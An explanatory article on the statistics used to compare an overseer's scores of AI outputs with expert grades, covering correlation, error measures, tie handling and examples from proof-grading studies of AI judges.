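# Agreement statistics for comparing overseer scores with expert grades

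## What is compared when an overseer is checked against experts

Agreement statistics measure how closely two sets of scores for the same items match. Examiners and doctors have long used them to compare one rater with another. Researchers studying AI oversight use them to test overseers by comparing their scores with expert grades. An overseer is a person, an AI judge or a team of both that scores an AI system's outputs, and expert grades come from people qualified to judge the work. Common statistics include the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations, the mean absolute error, the intraclass correlation and weighted kappa. The overseer that does best on one statistic may not do best on another.

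### Why experts supply the reference

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. It is hard to study directly because if nobody can judge a system's work, nobody can tell whether an overseer judged it well. Researchers therefore use tasks that some people can still judge. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed "sandwiching", which means choosing a task at which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then finding ways for the weaker group to reproduce the stronger group's judgements. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned this into an experimental design in which the non-experts get no help from the experts, who only evaluate the result at the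 end. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to users who lack the software knowledge to check what a model builds for them.

In their first experiment, Bowman and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with known answers instead of experts, so they could report the outcome as a percentage of right answers. People who could consult a chat model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. But most work we would want an overseer to judge has no answer key, and much of it is partly right.

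Checking only the final answer to a mathematics problem is a poor substitute for grading the proof. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, was asked to find every strictly increasing function from the real numbers onto themselves with g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. The model tried straight lines, found g(x) = 5x and declared it the only solution. The answer is correct, but the proof would earn little or nothing in a contest because it never rules out functions that are not straight lines.

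If experts instead grade the whole proof from 0 to 7, and the overseer's percentage is how often its score equals theirs, then a 6 in place of a 7 counts as much against the overseer as a 0 in place of a 7. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts independently graded the same 48 proofs. They gave identical grades to 58% of them, but this figure understates how closely they agreed, since 85% of their grades were within one point of each other and the average gap was 0.62 points.

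Reducing the grades to pass and fail avoids that problem but discards the order among the passes and among the fails. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and had several automated graders pick the best of each 16. Experts gave an average of 2.48 points to the proofs picked by a grader that only sorted them into correct and incorrect. The proofs picked by ProofGrader, which gives scores from 0 to 7, averaged 4.14, and always picking the best proof would have averaged 4.62. ProofGrader also used a reference solution and a marking scheme and took the median of five runs, so the finer scale may not explain the whole gain.

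### The data: tasks, systems and two scores per output

The data for comparing an overseer with experts form a table. Each row is a task, such as a mathematical problem, and each column is an AI system that answers it. Each cell holds one output and at least two numbers, the overseer's score x<sub>ij</sub> for system j on task i and the expert grade y<sub>ij</sub>. The agreement statistics are computed from these pairs. The overseer's offset, which many papers call bias, is the average signed difference x<sub>ij</sub> − y<sub>ij</sub> over all outputs. A positive offset means the overseer is too generous on average.

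Ma and colleagues built a table of this kind from 435 proofs, one by each of three systems for each of 145 contest problems. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) has a larger table, with proofs by each of five systems for 272 university-level problems. Seven AI judges scored the proofs under two rubrics, so each expert grade can be compared with fourteen AI scores. School exams fit the same layout, with students in place of systems. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) pairs a human score with a model's score for every student and question, and adds up the question scores to give each student's total.

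When the table has columns for several systems, one can average each system's scores and compare the overseer's averages with the experts'. Agreement on these averages may be higher or lower than agreement on single outputs. Some data sets don't include several systems to compare. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) used one solution to each of 90 olympiad problems, all from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 48 proofs of Ospanov and colleagues don't come from any system, because the researchers planted errors in correct solutions by hand, aiming for a chosen loss of points.

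An expert grade may be one person's opinion, an average, or a grade settled after disagreement. Ma and colleagues sent 41% of their proofs to more than one expert, who discussed their disagreements. Gonzalez and colleagues used two experts per problem where they could and called in a third when the two disagreed. A few grades may not have been chosen by any expert, because the researchers in that study entered a 0 when a system still returned no valid proof after three further attempts. Experts also make mistakes, so their grades are a somewhat noisy reference, which limits the agreement that even a very good overseer can reach.

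Most published measurements of agreement come from AI judges and automated graders, and far fewer come from human overseers. Cost is one likely reason. The expert grades in *QEDBENCH* took 48 people more than 1,000 hours, and its seven judges and two rubrics imply some 19,000 AI scores, more than a research budget could realistically cover with human participants. *Confirmation bias* (2025) did test human judges, who consulted a language model, and found no overall benefit from the extra assistance. The same statistics apply whether the overseer is a person or a program, since each formula takes a list of overseer scores and a list of expert grades. However, a good result for an AI judge is not evidence that a human overseer would do as well.

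### Proofs graded from 0 to 7

Mathematical proofs are the main real-world case in this field. Experts can usually settle whether a proof holds, AI systems produce many proofs, and olympiads have long graded them from 0 to 7. The table below compares two readings of that scale. The middle column has the definitions that Mahdavi and colleagues gave to their AI grader. The right column has the coarser labels into which Luong and colleagues sorted 1,000 expert-graded proofs.

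| Points | Definition | Coarse label |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Perfect | Correct |
| 6 | Negligible issues | Almost |
| 5 | One small flaw | Almost |
| 4 | Substantial progress | Almost |
| 3 | Partial progress | Partial |
| 2 | Minor progress | Partial |
| 1 | Trace of understanding | Partial |
| 0 | No progress | Incorrect |

In practice, graders make coarser distinctions than the eight-grade scale allows. Olympiad graders tend to decide first whether a solution is essentially complete, and then add or deduct a point or two. According to Luong and colleagues, the great majority of solutions therefore get either 0 to 2 points or 5 to 7. Grades are even more concentrated at the low end when the problems are hard. On MathArena, a website that publishes human grades for AI solutions to recent contests, so many solutions scored 0 that Mahdavi and colleagues removed some of them before their analysis.

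Marks for shell commands cluster as they do for proofs, since a command either works or it doesn't. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), human examiners gave 334 answers a mark in the lowest tenth of the scale, 521 a mark around 90%, and 133 a mark at the halfway point, with few marks elsewhere.

The pile-ups in the grades are a problem for measuring agreement because an overseer can often match the experts by guessing. Even after the thinning, an overseer who gave every MathArena proof the most common grade, without reading any of them, would have been within one point of the experts 56% of the time.

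### What the numbers on a scale mean

Whether subtracting one grade from another gives a meaningful result depends on the type of scale. On a nominal scale, the values are labels without an order. Mahdavi and colleagues used such labels for the errors they marked in proofs, such as proof by example, circular reasoning or calculation mistake, and two raters' labels can only match or differ. An ordinal scale adds an order. The same researchers graded their 90 olympiad solutions from 1 (incorrect) to 4 (correct), where a 3 is better than a 2 but the scale doesn't define by how much. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal gaps stand for equal differences. Of these three types, only the interval scale gives differences and averages a plain meaning.

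Proof grades fall between ordinal and interval scales. *Guidance for problem captains* (Chen, 2025), a guide for people who write olympiad rubrics, mentions a type of rubric that graders summarise as "2 + 2 = 7", in which either half of a two-part problem earns 2 points and both halves together earn 7. The first half a contestant solves is therefore worth 2 points and the second is worth 5. The values on the *QEDBENCH* scale are also unevenly spaced: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1.

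Researchers still average such grades, and converting between scales adds further assumptions. Mahdavi and colleagues converted their 1-to-4 grades to the olympiad scale with the rule 2x − 1, which gives 1, 3, 5 and 7. The equal steps come from the formula, and the lowest grade becomes a 1 even though it covers solutions that would get 0 at an olympiad. Luong and colleagues use coarse labels, in which a proof that experts graded 4 counts as "Almost". They convert an AI grader's "Almost" back into 6 points, so a grader that picks the right label for this proof is still two points off.

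Averaging grades is defensible within a contest, because a contest ranks people by their total points and so treats every point as equal, whatever mathematics earned it. Averaging is harder to defend when the grade has to represent the quality of a proof. The order of the grades is then more reliable than the distances between them, so it matters whether a statistic uses only the order or also the distances.

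### Association and absolute agreement

An overseer's scores can agree with expert grades in two senses. Association means that the scores rise and fall with the grades, whatever their level or spread. Absolute agreement means that the scores are close to the grades themselves. An overseer that ranks essays in the same order as the experts but marks far more harshly can have high association and very little absolute agreement.

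Mahdavi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the MathArena problems and solutions, without reference solutions, and asked for a grade from 0 to 7 in a single pass. Its scores had a respectable Pearson correlation of 0.67 with the human grades, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one, but they missed those grades by 2.3 points on average. The human grades were on average 1.87 points from their centre, so giving every proof that central score would have produced a smaller average error. The model was within one point of the human grade for 32% of the proofs, while always giving the most common grade would have achieved this for 56%. Much of the error arose because the model tended to score weak and half-finished proofs too high.

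AI judges were also generous in *QEDBENCH*, where Gonzalez and colleagues measured offsets of up to +0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5 and +0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick on a 0-to-1 scale. With a passing mark of 0.9, Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the human experts passed 67.7%. An offset alone does not show how well a judge tells good proofs from bad ones, because a judge that added the same amount to every grade would still rank the proofs correctly despite getting nearly every grade wrong.

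### Three imaginary overseers

The difference is easier to see in a data set small enough to check by hand. Experts graded eight outputs on a scale from 0 to 10, and three imaginary overseers scored the same outputs.

| Output | Expert grade | Overseer A | Overseer B | Overseer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
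| 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 7 |

Overseer A adds two points to every grade, so it reproduces the gaps between outputs exactly but never gives the experts' number. Overseer B only gives scores from 3 to 5. It never scores a worse output above a better one, but it gives a 5 to outputs that the experts graded 5, 6 and 7, and a 3 to work they considered worthless. Overseer C makes errors of at most one point in both directions, which cancel out over the eight outputs. However, it puts some close pairs in the wrong order, for example by scoring output 5 below output 4.

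Which of the three is the best overseer?

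## Pearson correlation and mean absolute error

Overseer A is the best of the three by Pearson correlation, and overseer C is the worst. Mean absolute error reverses the order. The two results are compatible because Pearson correlation measures association, while mean absolute error measures absolute agreement.

### Pearson's r

Pearson's r measures how closely the pairs of scores fit a straight line. It ranges from 1, if every pair lies on one rising line, to −1, if every pair lies on one falling line. For n outputs with overseer scores x<sub>i</sub> and expert grades y<sub>i</sub>, the formula is

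r = Σ(x<sub>i</sub> − x̄)(y<sub>i</sub> − ȳ) / √[ Σ(x<sub>i</sub> − x̄)² · Σ(y<sub>i</sub> − ȳ)² ]

where x̄ and ȳ are the two averages. A product in the top sum is positive when overseer and expert both put the output above their own average, or both put it below. The bottom half of the formula measures how widely the two sets of scores spread, and dividing by it keeps r between −1 and 1.

Overseer C is easy to work through because its scores and the expert grades both average 3. Output 8 got a 7 from both, so it adds 4 × 4 = 16 to the numerator. Output 5 adds nothing because its expert grade is average. The eight products add up to 49, and the squared deviations add up to 52 each for the experts and C, so r = 49/52 = 0.942. For overseer B, the numerator is 17 and B's squared deviations add up to 6, so r = 17/√(6 × 52) = 0.962.

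Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive number, leaves r unchanged. Suppose an overseer replaces each score x<sub>i</sub> with a + bx<sub>i</sub>, where b is positive:

1. The average score becomes a + bx̄.
2. Each deviation from the average becomes (a + bx<sub>i</sub>) − (a + bx̄) = b(x<sub>i</sub> − x̄), so the constant a drops out.
3. The top of the formula is now b times as large as before.
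4. The sum of the overseer's squared deviations is b² times as large, so the bottom of the formula, which takes a square root, is also b times as large. The two factors cancel.

Overseer A's scores are the expert grades transformed with a = 2 and b = 1, so its r is exactly 1.00. An overseer that gave every output a tenth of its expert grade, and so never scored above 0.7, would also have an r of 1.00.

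An r close to 1 therefore doesn't rule out a consistent error. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) describes an AI agent that marked the handwritten exams of 20 university students. Its totals correlated with the human grader's at r = 0.97 but were 0.68 marks higher on average, even though the researchers had given the agent three rubric files.

### Errors in points

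Two further statistics use the size of the error on each output, x<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>, and, like the offset, are in the same units as the grades:

- Mean absolute error: MAE = (1/n) Σ|x<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>|
- Root mean squared error: RMSE = √[ (1/n) Σ(x<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>)² ]

MAE gives every point of error the same weight, so one error of four points counts as much as four errors of one point. RMSE gives large errors more weight because it squares each error before averaging. Over eight outputs, one error of four points produces an RMSE of 1.41, while four errors of one point produce 0.71. The MAE is 0.5 in both cases. The offset keeps the sign of each error, so errors in opposite directions cancel, and an overseer that is often wrong can have an offset of zero.

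| Overseer | r | MAE | RMSE | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | +2.00 |
| B | 0.962 | 1.75 | 2.00 | +1.00 |
| C | 0.942 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

A and B have the same RMSE even though B has the lower MAE. A is always off by two points, whereas B is off by three points on the two worthless outputs, and squaring gives those larger errors more weight.

An RMSE well above the MAE suggests that a few large errors make up much of the total error. The two experts who graded the same 48 proofs for Ospanov and colleagues differed by 0.62 points on average, with an RMSE of 1.09. They were more than two points apart on only 6% of the proofs, and these account for roughly half of the squared error.

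The choice between MAE and RMSE also affects how best to combine repeated scores. The mean of a set of numbers minimizes the total squared distance to them, and the median minimizes the total absolute distance. Ma and colleagues saw the corresponding pattern when they ran their o3-based grader five times on each proof. The mean of the five scores gave the lower RMSE (1.169, against 1.185 for the median), and the median gave the lower MAE (0.926, against 0.940 for the mean). These differences are too small to matter much in practice.

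The squared error splits into three parts, which shows how r and RMSE are related. If s<sub>x</sub> and s<sub>y</sub> are the standard deviations of the overseer's scores and the expert grades, then

RMSE² = offset² + (s<sub>x</sub> − s<sub>y</sub>)² + 2s<sub>x</sub>s<sub>y</sub>(1 − r)

The first part comes from scoring too high or too low overall (offset), the second from using too much or too little of the scale, and the third from imperfect correlation. Overseer A's squared error of 4 comes entirely from offset. Overseer B's squared error is also 4, with 1.00 from offset, 2.83 from its narrow range of scores and 0.17 from imperfect correlation. Overseer C's squared error of 0.75 comes entirely from imperfect correlation. Only the third part lowers r, which is why C has the lowest r.

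A high r is still useful, because offset and narrow range are easy to correct if we have expert grades for some of the outputs. We can fit the straight line that best converts the overseer's scores into expert grades, and the RMSE that remains is s<sub>y</sub>√(1 − r²). For overseer B, the line converts scores of 3, 4 and 5 into 0.2, 3.0 and 5.8. This reduces B's RMSE from 2.00 to 0.69, which is lower than the 0.85 C reaches with its own best line. So r describes how accurate the scores could become after rescaling, while MAE measures their accuracy as given. But the rescaled scores are only trustworthy if the overseer marks new outputs the same way as those used to fit the line.

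Sometimes subtracting a constant from a grader's scores would achieve most of the error reduction that retraining does. Ospanov and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to grade proofs into which another AI model had inserted errors worth a chosen number of points. When the grader had a reference solution and marking scheme, training reduced its RMSE from 4.00 to 2.08 and its offset from +3.23 to +0.27. Subtracting 3.23 points from each of the untrained model's scores would have reduced its RMSE to about 2.4.

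### Reading r, MAE and offset together

*Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) reported all three statistics for AI graders that marked 3,041 student answers to computer science questions. An instructor had graded each answer from 0 to 10. The comparison works the same way for student answers as for answers from AI systems.

| Grader | r | MAE | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.813 | 1.39 | −0.55 |
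| Qwen-flash | 0.785 | 1.61 | +1.28 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.815 | 1.22 | +0.06 |

DeepSeek and Gemini have nearly identical correlations, but DeepSeek marked students down by about half a point on average, while Gemini was neutral. Qwen's correlation is only slightly lower, but Qwen would give a student almost two points more than DeepSeek would.

A single offset can also mislead when it averages over different kinds of work. DeepSeek was strict on questions about software architecture (−1.16) and somewhat lenient on questions about Spring Boot, a Java framework (+0.32). Adding 0.55 to all of its scores would remove the overall offset but make it even more lenient on Spring Boot. Qwen's offset on the Spring Boot questions was +2.27 and its MAE was 2.36. These values can be this close only if nearly all the error is in one direction, so Qwen was hardly ever too strict on those questions.

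Something similar can happen with AI systems instead of topics. The o3-based grader that Ma and colleagues tested had an overall offset of almost exactly zero, but it scored o3's own proofs 0.37 points too low on average and Gemini's 0.31 points too high. A comparison of the two systems using its scores would therefore have favoured Gemini.

An offset also doesn't show how much the individual differences vary around it. Many medical studies therefore report limits of agreement, which are the average difference plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them fall within these limits. The Claude Code study found a correlation of 0.97, but its limits of agreement are more useful to a student near the pass mark. They ran from 0.66 marks below the human grader's total to 2.01 marks above it.

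### Outliers and the spread of quality

The value of r depends on which outputs are included as well as on the overseer, and one unusual output can change it greatly. Suppose experts grade four poor outputs 0, 1, 0 and 1, and an overseer scores them 0, 0, 1 and 1. The correlation is exactly 0. Adding a fifth output that both give a perfect 10 raises r to 0.99, although the overseer is no better at telling the first four apart. The MAE only falls from 0.5 to 0.4. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives a similar example from machine translation, in which adding one point at (100, 100) to a noisy set of scores raises r to 0.99.

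A cluster of excellent outputs can have the same effect as a single one. This matters for proofs because many are either complete or worthless. Mahdavi and colleagues think this explains much of the correlation they found for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could recognise complete proofs but had trouble judging how much progress the incomplete ones made. A scatter plot of the scores against the grades would show such clusters.

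Even without outliers, r rises with the spread of quality in the sample. Suppose an overseer's score is the expert grade plus a random error with variance 1, and the error has nothing to do with the grade. If the expert grades have variance V, then the overseer's scores have variance V + 1 and the covariance of scores and grades is V, which gives

r = V / √[V(V + 1)] = √[V / (V + 1)]

The eight expert grades in the running example have variance 6.5, so r would be 0.93. On a set of outputs whose grades have variance 1, the same overseer's r would be only 0.71, even though its errors are just as large and its MAE is the same. Statisticians call this effect restriction of range.

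For example, if the researchers had collected only outputs 1 to 5, which the experts graded from 0 to 3, overseer C's r would be 0.71 instead of 0.94, and its MAE would be 0.80 instead of 0.75.

Comparing correlations from different data sets is therefore risky, as is treating a fixed value such as 0.8 as good enough. Adding some very poor outputs to a test set will usually raise r, and dropping the easiest and hardest tasks will usually lower it. Mahdavi and colleagues removed some of the MathArena proofs graded zero, which changed the spread of the grades, so their correlations aren't comparable with ones computed on all the proofs.

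The same problem can arise between parts of one study. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people and two small AI judges scored 300 answers by GPT-2, an early language model, from 0 to 100. One judge, LLaMA-3-8B, had an r of 0.59 on factual questions and only 0.08 on reasoning questions, but its MAE was about 26 on both. The judge may have been worse at telling good reasoning from bad, or GPT-2's answers to the reasoning questions may have been so uniformly poor that there was little to tell apart. The correlations can't distinguish these explanations, but the standard deviation of the human scores in each category would help.

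Over all 300 answers, r was also too imprecise to separate the two judges. Its 95% confidence interval was 0.15 to 0.41 for LLaMA-3-8B and 0.18 to 0.49 for Qwen2.5-7B. MAE did separate them, at 27.7 for LLaMA-3-8B and 18.6 for Qwen2.5-7B, with intervals that don't overlap. Most of that difference came from LLaMA-3-8B's higher scores, which had an offset of +23, compared with +9.5 for Qwen2.5-7B.

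Correlation is also hard to interpret when the overseer's own scores vary little. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of 0.00 and −0.04 between two AI graders and human scores on mathematics answers. This is probably because both graders gave most answers nearly full marks. If most answers deserved those marks, the grading could be fairly accurate despite the near-zero correlations.

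If an overseer gives every output the same score, r is undefined because the formula divides by zero. This creates a loophole when researchers average per-task correlations, since they usually leave out tasks without a value. Deutsch and colleagues rounded an automatic translation metric's scores into a few broad bands. All the translations of many hard sentences then got the same score, so those sentences dropped out of the average and the metric looked much better. They used Kendall's rank correlation but point out that Pearson's r has the same weakness. Reporting the number of tasks included in the average would expose the problem.

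### The constant-guess baseline

MAE is always defined, and the spread of quality doesn't affect it the way it affects r. Its main weakness is that guessing can produce a low MAE when the grades cluster. Suppose 90 of 100 proofs deserve a 0 and the other 10 deserve a 7. An overseer who gives every proof a 0 has an MAE of 0.7, which is lower than the 0.926 that ProofGrader achieved by grading a more varied set of proofs.

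An MAE should therefore be compared with a baseline, the MAE of the best constant guess. The best constant for MAE is the median expert grade. For RMSE it is the mean, which gives an RMSE equal to the standard deviation of the expert grades. In the running example, giving every output a 3 produces an MAE of 2.25 and an RMSE of 2.55. Overseer A's MAE of 2.00 is only slightly better than the 2.25 baseline, despite its perfect correlation, while overseer C's MAE of 0.75 is a third of the baseline.

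Gemini 2.5 Pro's single-pass scores for the MathArena proofs had a higher MAE and a higher RMSE than a constant guess. Mahdavi and colleagues found an RMSE of 2.745. The human grades had a standard deviation of 2.42, which is the RMSE of giving every proof the mean grade. Doing so would have reduced the MAE by about 20% and the RMSE by 12%.

The model could still tell better proofs from worse ones to some extent. With an r of 0.665, the best straight-line conversion of its scores would have brought the RMSE down to about 1.8, well below that of the constant guess. But it used the scale badly. Like overseer B, it almost never gave a score below 3.

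The single-pass grader did little better on the researchers' other data set, 90 solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist. Its r was 0.601, and its MAE of 1.756 was slightly worse than the 1.68 of a constant guess. Its RMSE of 2.211 was almost equal to the standard deviation of 2.22.

The researchers then built graders that work in several steps. The simplest finds a reference solution similar to the proof and grades the proof with that solution at hand. A longer version also breaks the reference solution into its main steps and writes a rubric that divides the seven points among them. A further variant gives more points to steps that are harder to think of. These are the results on MathArena:

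| Grader | r | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess at the mean | undefined | 1.87 | 2.42 |
| Single pass | 0.67 | 2.32 | 2.75 |
| Reference solution | 0.71 | 2.27 | 2.66 |
| Reference solution and rubric | 0.73 | 1.49 | 2.09 |
| Rubric weighted by difficulty | 0.79 | 1.33 | 1.98 |

The reference solution alone raised r from 0.67 to 0.71, but the errors remained larger than those of a constant guess. Adding the rubric raised r by only another 0.02 but cut the MAE from 2.27 to 1.49. The correlations alone would therefore hide most of the rubric's benefit. The rubric mainly led the grader to give low scores to proofs that had made no progress, which corrected the level of the scores much more than their order.

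Averaging repeated runs of the same grader brought no consistent improvement, so the extra steps probably helped for reasons other than the additional computing time. Averaging four different multi-step graders worked better, reaching an r of 0.80 and an MAE of 1.11 on the shortlist problems. The lowest MAE on MathArena was 1.26, from a variant that awards points for reaching the same intermediate results as the reference solution. That is still about two thirds of the MAE from giving every proof the average grade.

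## Spearman and Kendall correlations and the treatment of ties

Spearman's rho (ρ) and Kendall's tau (τ) measure association using only the order of the scores, so they suit proof grades, whose order is more reliable than their spacing. Ties complicate both measures. A tie is a pair of outputs with the same score from the expert, the overseer or both. Ties can be counted in several ways, and the choice can decide which overseer looks better.

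### Spearman's rho

Spearman's rho is Pearson's r calculated on ranks instead of scores. We rank the outputs from the lowest expert grade to the highest, rank them again by overseer score, and put the two sets of ranks into the formula for r. Tied outputs each get the average of the ranks they occupy. In the running example, the experts graded both output 1 and output 2 as 0, so each gets a rank of 1.5, the average of 1 and 2.

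| Output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rank | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Overseer B's rank | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Overseer C's rank | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 8 |

The average rank is 4.5 in every row. The squared deviations from it add up to 41.5 for the experts and 37.5 for B, and the products of the two sets of deviations add up to 37.5. This gives B a ρ of 37.5/√(41.5 × 37.5) = 0.951. For C, ρ is 37.25/41.5 = 0.898. Overseer A's ranks are identical to the experts', so its ρ is 1.

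Textbooks often give a shortcut, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/[n(n² − 1)], where d is the difference between an output's two ranks. It is exact only when there are no ties. In the running example the error is less than 0.002, but with clustered grades the shortcut can fail badly. Suppose again that 90 of 100 proofs deserve a 0 and the other 10 a 7, and that an overseer gives every proof a 0. Its ρ is undefined because its ranks don't vary, but the shortcut gives 0.865.

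### What ranks discard

Ranks preserve only the order of the scores, so any transformation that keeps the order and the ties leaves ρ and τ unchanged, whereas r stays the same only if the transformation is also linear. An overseer who gave each output the square of its expert grade would have an r of 0.97, an MAE of 12.5 points and a ρ of exactly 1.

Rank correlations use only the order of the scores, which is useful when the spacing of the expert scale is arbitrary. Under the "2 + 2 = 7" rubrics mentioned earlier, the step from 2 to 7 points needn't represent more mathematics than the step from 0 to 2, and an overseer who spaces the scores differently isn't necessarily wrong. Order is also all that matters if the scores are used only to pick the best of several outputs.

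Ranks also limit the influence of outliers but don't remove it. In the earlier example with four poor outputs, adding a perfect one raises ρ from 0 to 0.56 and r to 0.99.

Rank correlations can give trivial differences as much weight as large ones. If eight proofs all deserve between 6.8 and 7 points, an overseer whose scores are always within a tenth of a point could still rank them almost at random and get a low ρ. Deutsch and colleagues therefore recommend reporting Pearson's r together with Kendall's tau when both the order and the straight-line fit matter.

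### Kendall's tau and the five kinds of pairs

Kendall's tau compares the outputs two at a time. Eight outputs form 28 pairs. A pair is concordant if the overseer and the expert put its two outputs in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. Pairs with a tie are neither, whether the tie is in the expert's grades only, the overseer's scores only, or both.

| Pairs | Symbol | A | B | C |
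|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordant | n<sub>c</sub> | 27 | 21 | 23 |
| Discordant | n<sub>d</sub> | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Tied by the expert only | t<sub>e</sub> | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tied by the overseer only | t<sub>o</sub> | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Tied by both | t<sub>eo</sub> | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Without ties, tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. A tau of 0.5 then means the overseer orders 75% of the pairs correctly and 25% wrongly.

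Spearman's rho has no such simple interpretation, because it gives more weight to an output that is many ranks out of place. For example, two overseers who each rank eight outputs and put 7 of the 28 pairs in the wrong order both have a tau of 0.5, but their rhos can differ. If one overseer ranks the worst output first and orders the other seven correctly, rho is 0.33. If the other reverses the order within the worst three outputs, within the next three and within the best two, rho is 0.79. Rho is therefore the more sensitive measure when the concern is an overseer who occasionally mistakes a worthless output for an excellent one.

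Kendall's tau is usually closer to zero than Spearman's ρ on the same data, so an overseer with a ρ of 0.7 in one paper isn't necessarily better than an overseer with a tau of 0.6 in another.

### Four correlations and an accuracy

Tau has several versions, which differ in how they treat ties. In the formulas below, N is the total number of pairs, n is the number of outputs, and k is the number of different scores used by the overseer or by the expert, whichever is smaller.

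| Statistic | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | (n<sub>c</sub> − n<sub>d</sub>) / N | 0.964 | 0.750 | 0.714 |
| Tau-b | (n<sub>c</sub> − n<sub>d</sub>) / √[(n<sub>c</sub> + n<sub>d</sub> + t<sub>e</sub>)(n<sub>c</sub> + n<sub>d</sub> + t<sub>o</sub>)] | 1.00 | 0.882 | 0.741 |
| Tau-c | 2k(n<sub>c</sub> − n<sub>d</sub>) / [n²(k − 1)] | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.729 |
| Gamma | (n<sub>c</sub> − n<sub>d</sub>) / (n<sub>c</sub> + n<sub>d</sub>) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.769 |
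| acc<sub>eq</sub> | (n<sub>c</sub> + t<sub>eo</sub>) / N | 1.00 | 0.786 | 0.821 |

Tau-a divides by the total number of pairs, including tied ones, so it can't reach 1 if there are any ties. Overseer A reproduces the experts' order and their one tie but gets only 0.964.

Tau-b corrects for ties. The first bracket under the root counts the pairs to which the overseer gives different scores, and the second counts the pairs to which the expert gives different grades. Tau-b reaches 1 when the overseer and expert tie the same pairs and order all the others the same way. In most papers, "Kendall's tau" refers to tau-b, though many don't specify this.

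Tau-c divides by the largest number of untied pairs that n outputs could form with only k different scores. It is therefore lenient towards an overseer who uses a coarse scale. Overseer B uses only three scores, and its tau-c is the same as A's. (The formula that Deutsch and colleagues print lacks the factor 2, which halves the values.)

Goodman and Kruskal's gamma leaves out all tied pairs. B never reverses a pair, so its gamma is 1, the same as for a perfect copy of the expert grades. An overseer could reach a gamma of 1 by scoring the best output highest and giving all the others equal scores.

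Deutsch and colleagues proposed acc<sub>eq</sub>, the share of pairs that the overseer and the expert rank the same way. If both give the two items in a pair equal scores, that counts as agreement.

### Why one statistic prefers overseer C

Of the five statistics in the table, only acc<sub>eq</sub> ranks C above B. B's only error is tying six pairs that the experts separate, such as the outputs graded 6 and 7. C reverses three pairs, ties one that the experts separate, and separates one that they tie.

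acc<sub>eq</sub> counts all of these as wrong pairs, six for B and five for C. The correlations penalize B's ties much less, because a tie adds nothing to the numerator while a reversal subtracts one. Gamma excludes ties altogether. The choice of statistic therefore depends on whether failing to see a difference is as bad as getting it backwards.

Whether B or C is the better overseer depends on how we use the scores. Suppose we use them to choose the better output of a pair, and toss a coin when the overseer gives both the same score. Of the 27 pairs that the experts graded differently, B would choose correctly on 24 on average and C on 23.5, so B would be slightly better, as the correlations indicate. If we instead want to know which outputs are equally good, B's many ties are misleading, because the experts gave equal grades to only one of the seven pairs that B tied.

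Deutsch and colleagues suggest reporting precision and recall for this purpose. B correctly orders every pair of outputs that it doesn't tie (100% precision), but only 78% of the pairs that the experts don't tie (78% recall). C has 85% precision and 85% recall. These percentages describe the difference between the two overseers better than any single coefficient.

### Ties in expert grades

The running example has only one expert tie. When there are many, the correlations can fail to reflect serious errors. In an example from Deutsch and colleagues, the experts grade six outputs 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One overseer copies these grades but swaps the last two. Another scores the outputs 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, inventing an order among four equally bad outputs. The first gets one of the 15 pairs wrong and the second gets six wrong, but tau-b is 0.78 for the first and 0.77 for the second. Gamma is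 higher for the second, at 1.00 against 0.78. The value of acc<sub>eq</sub> is 0.93 for the first and 0.60 for the second.

Expert scores can contain many ties. Deutsch and colleagues studied data from WMT, a yearly machine translation conference, in which expert translators scored each translation by the number and severity of its errors. Among pairs of German translations of the same English sentence, 53% had equal scores, and in most of these pairs both translations were free of errors. The share of ties was 42% and 44% for two other language pairs. As translation systems improve, more translations will be free of errors and will therefore tie.

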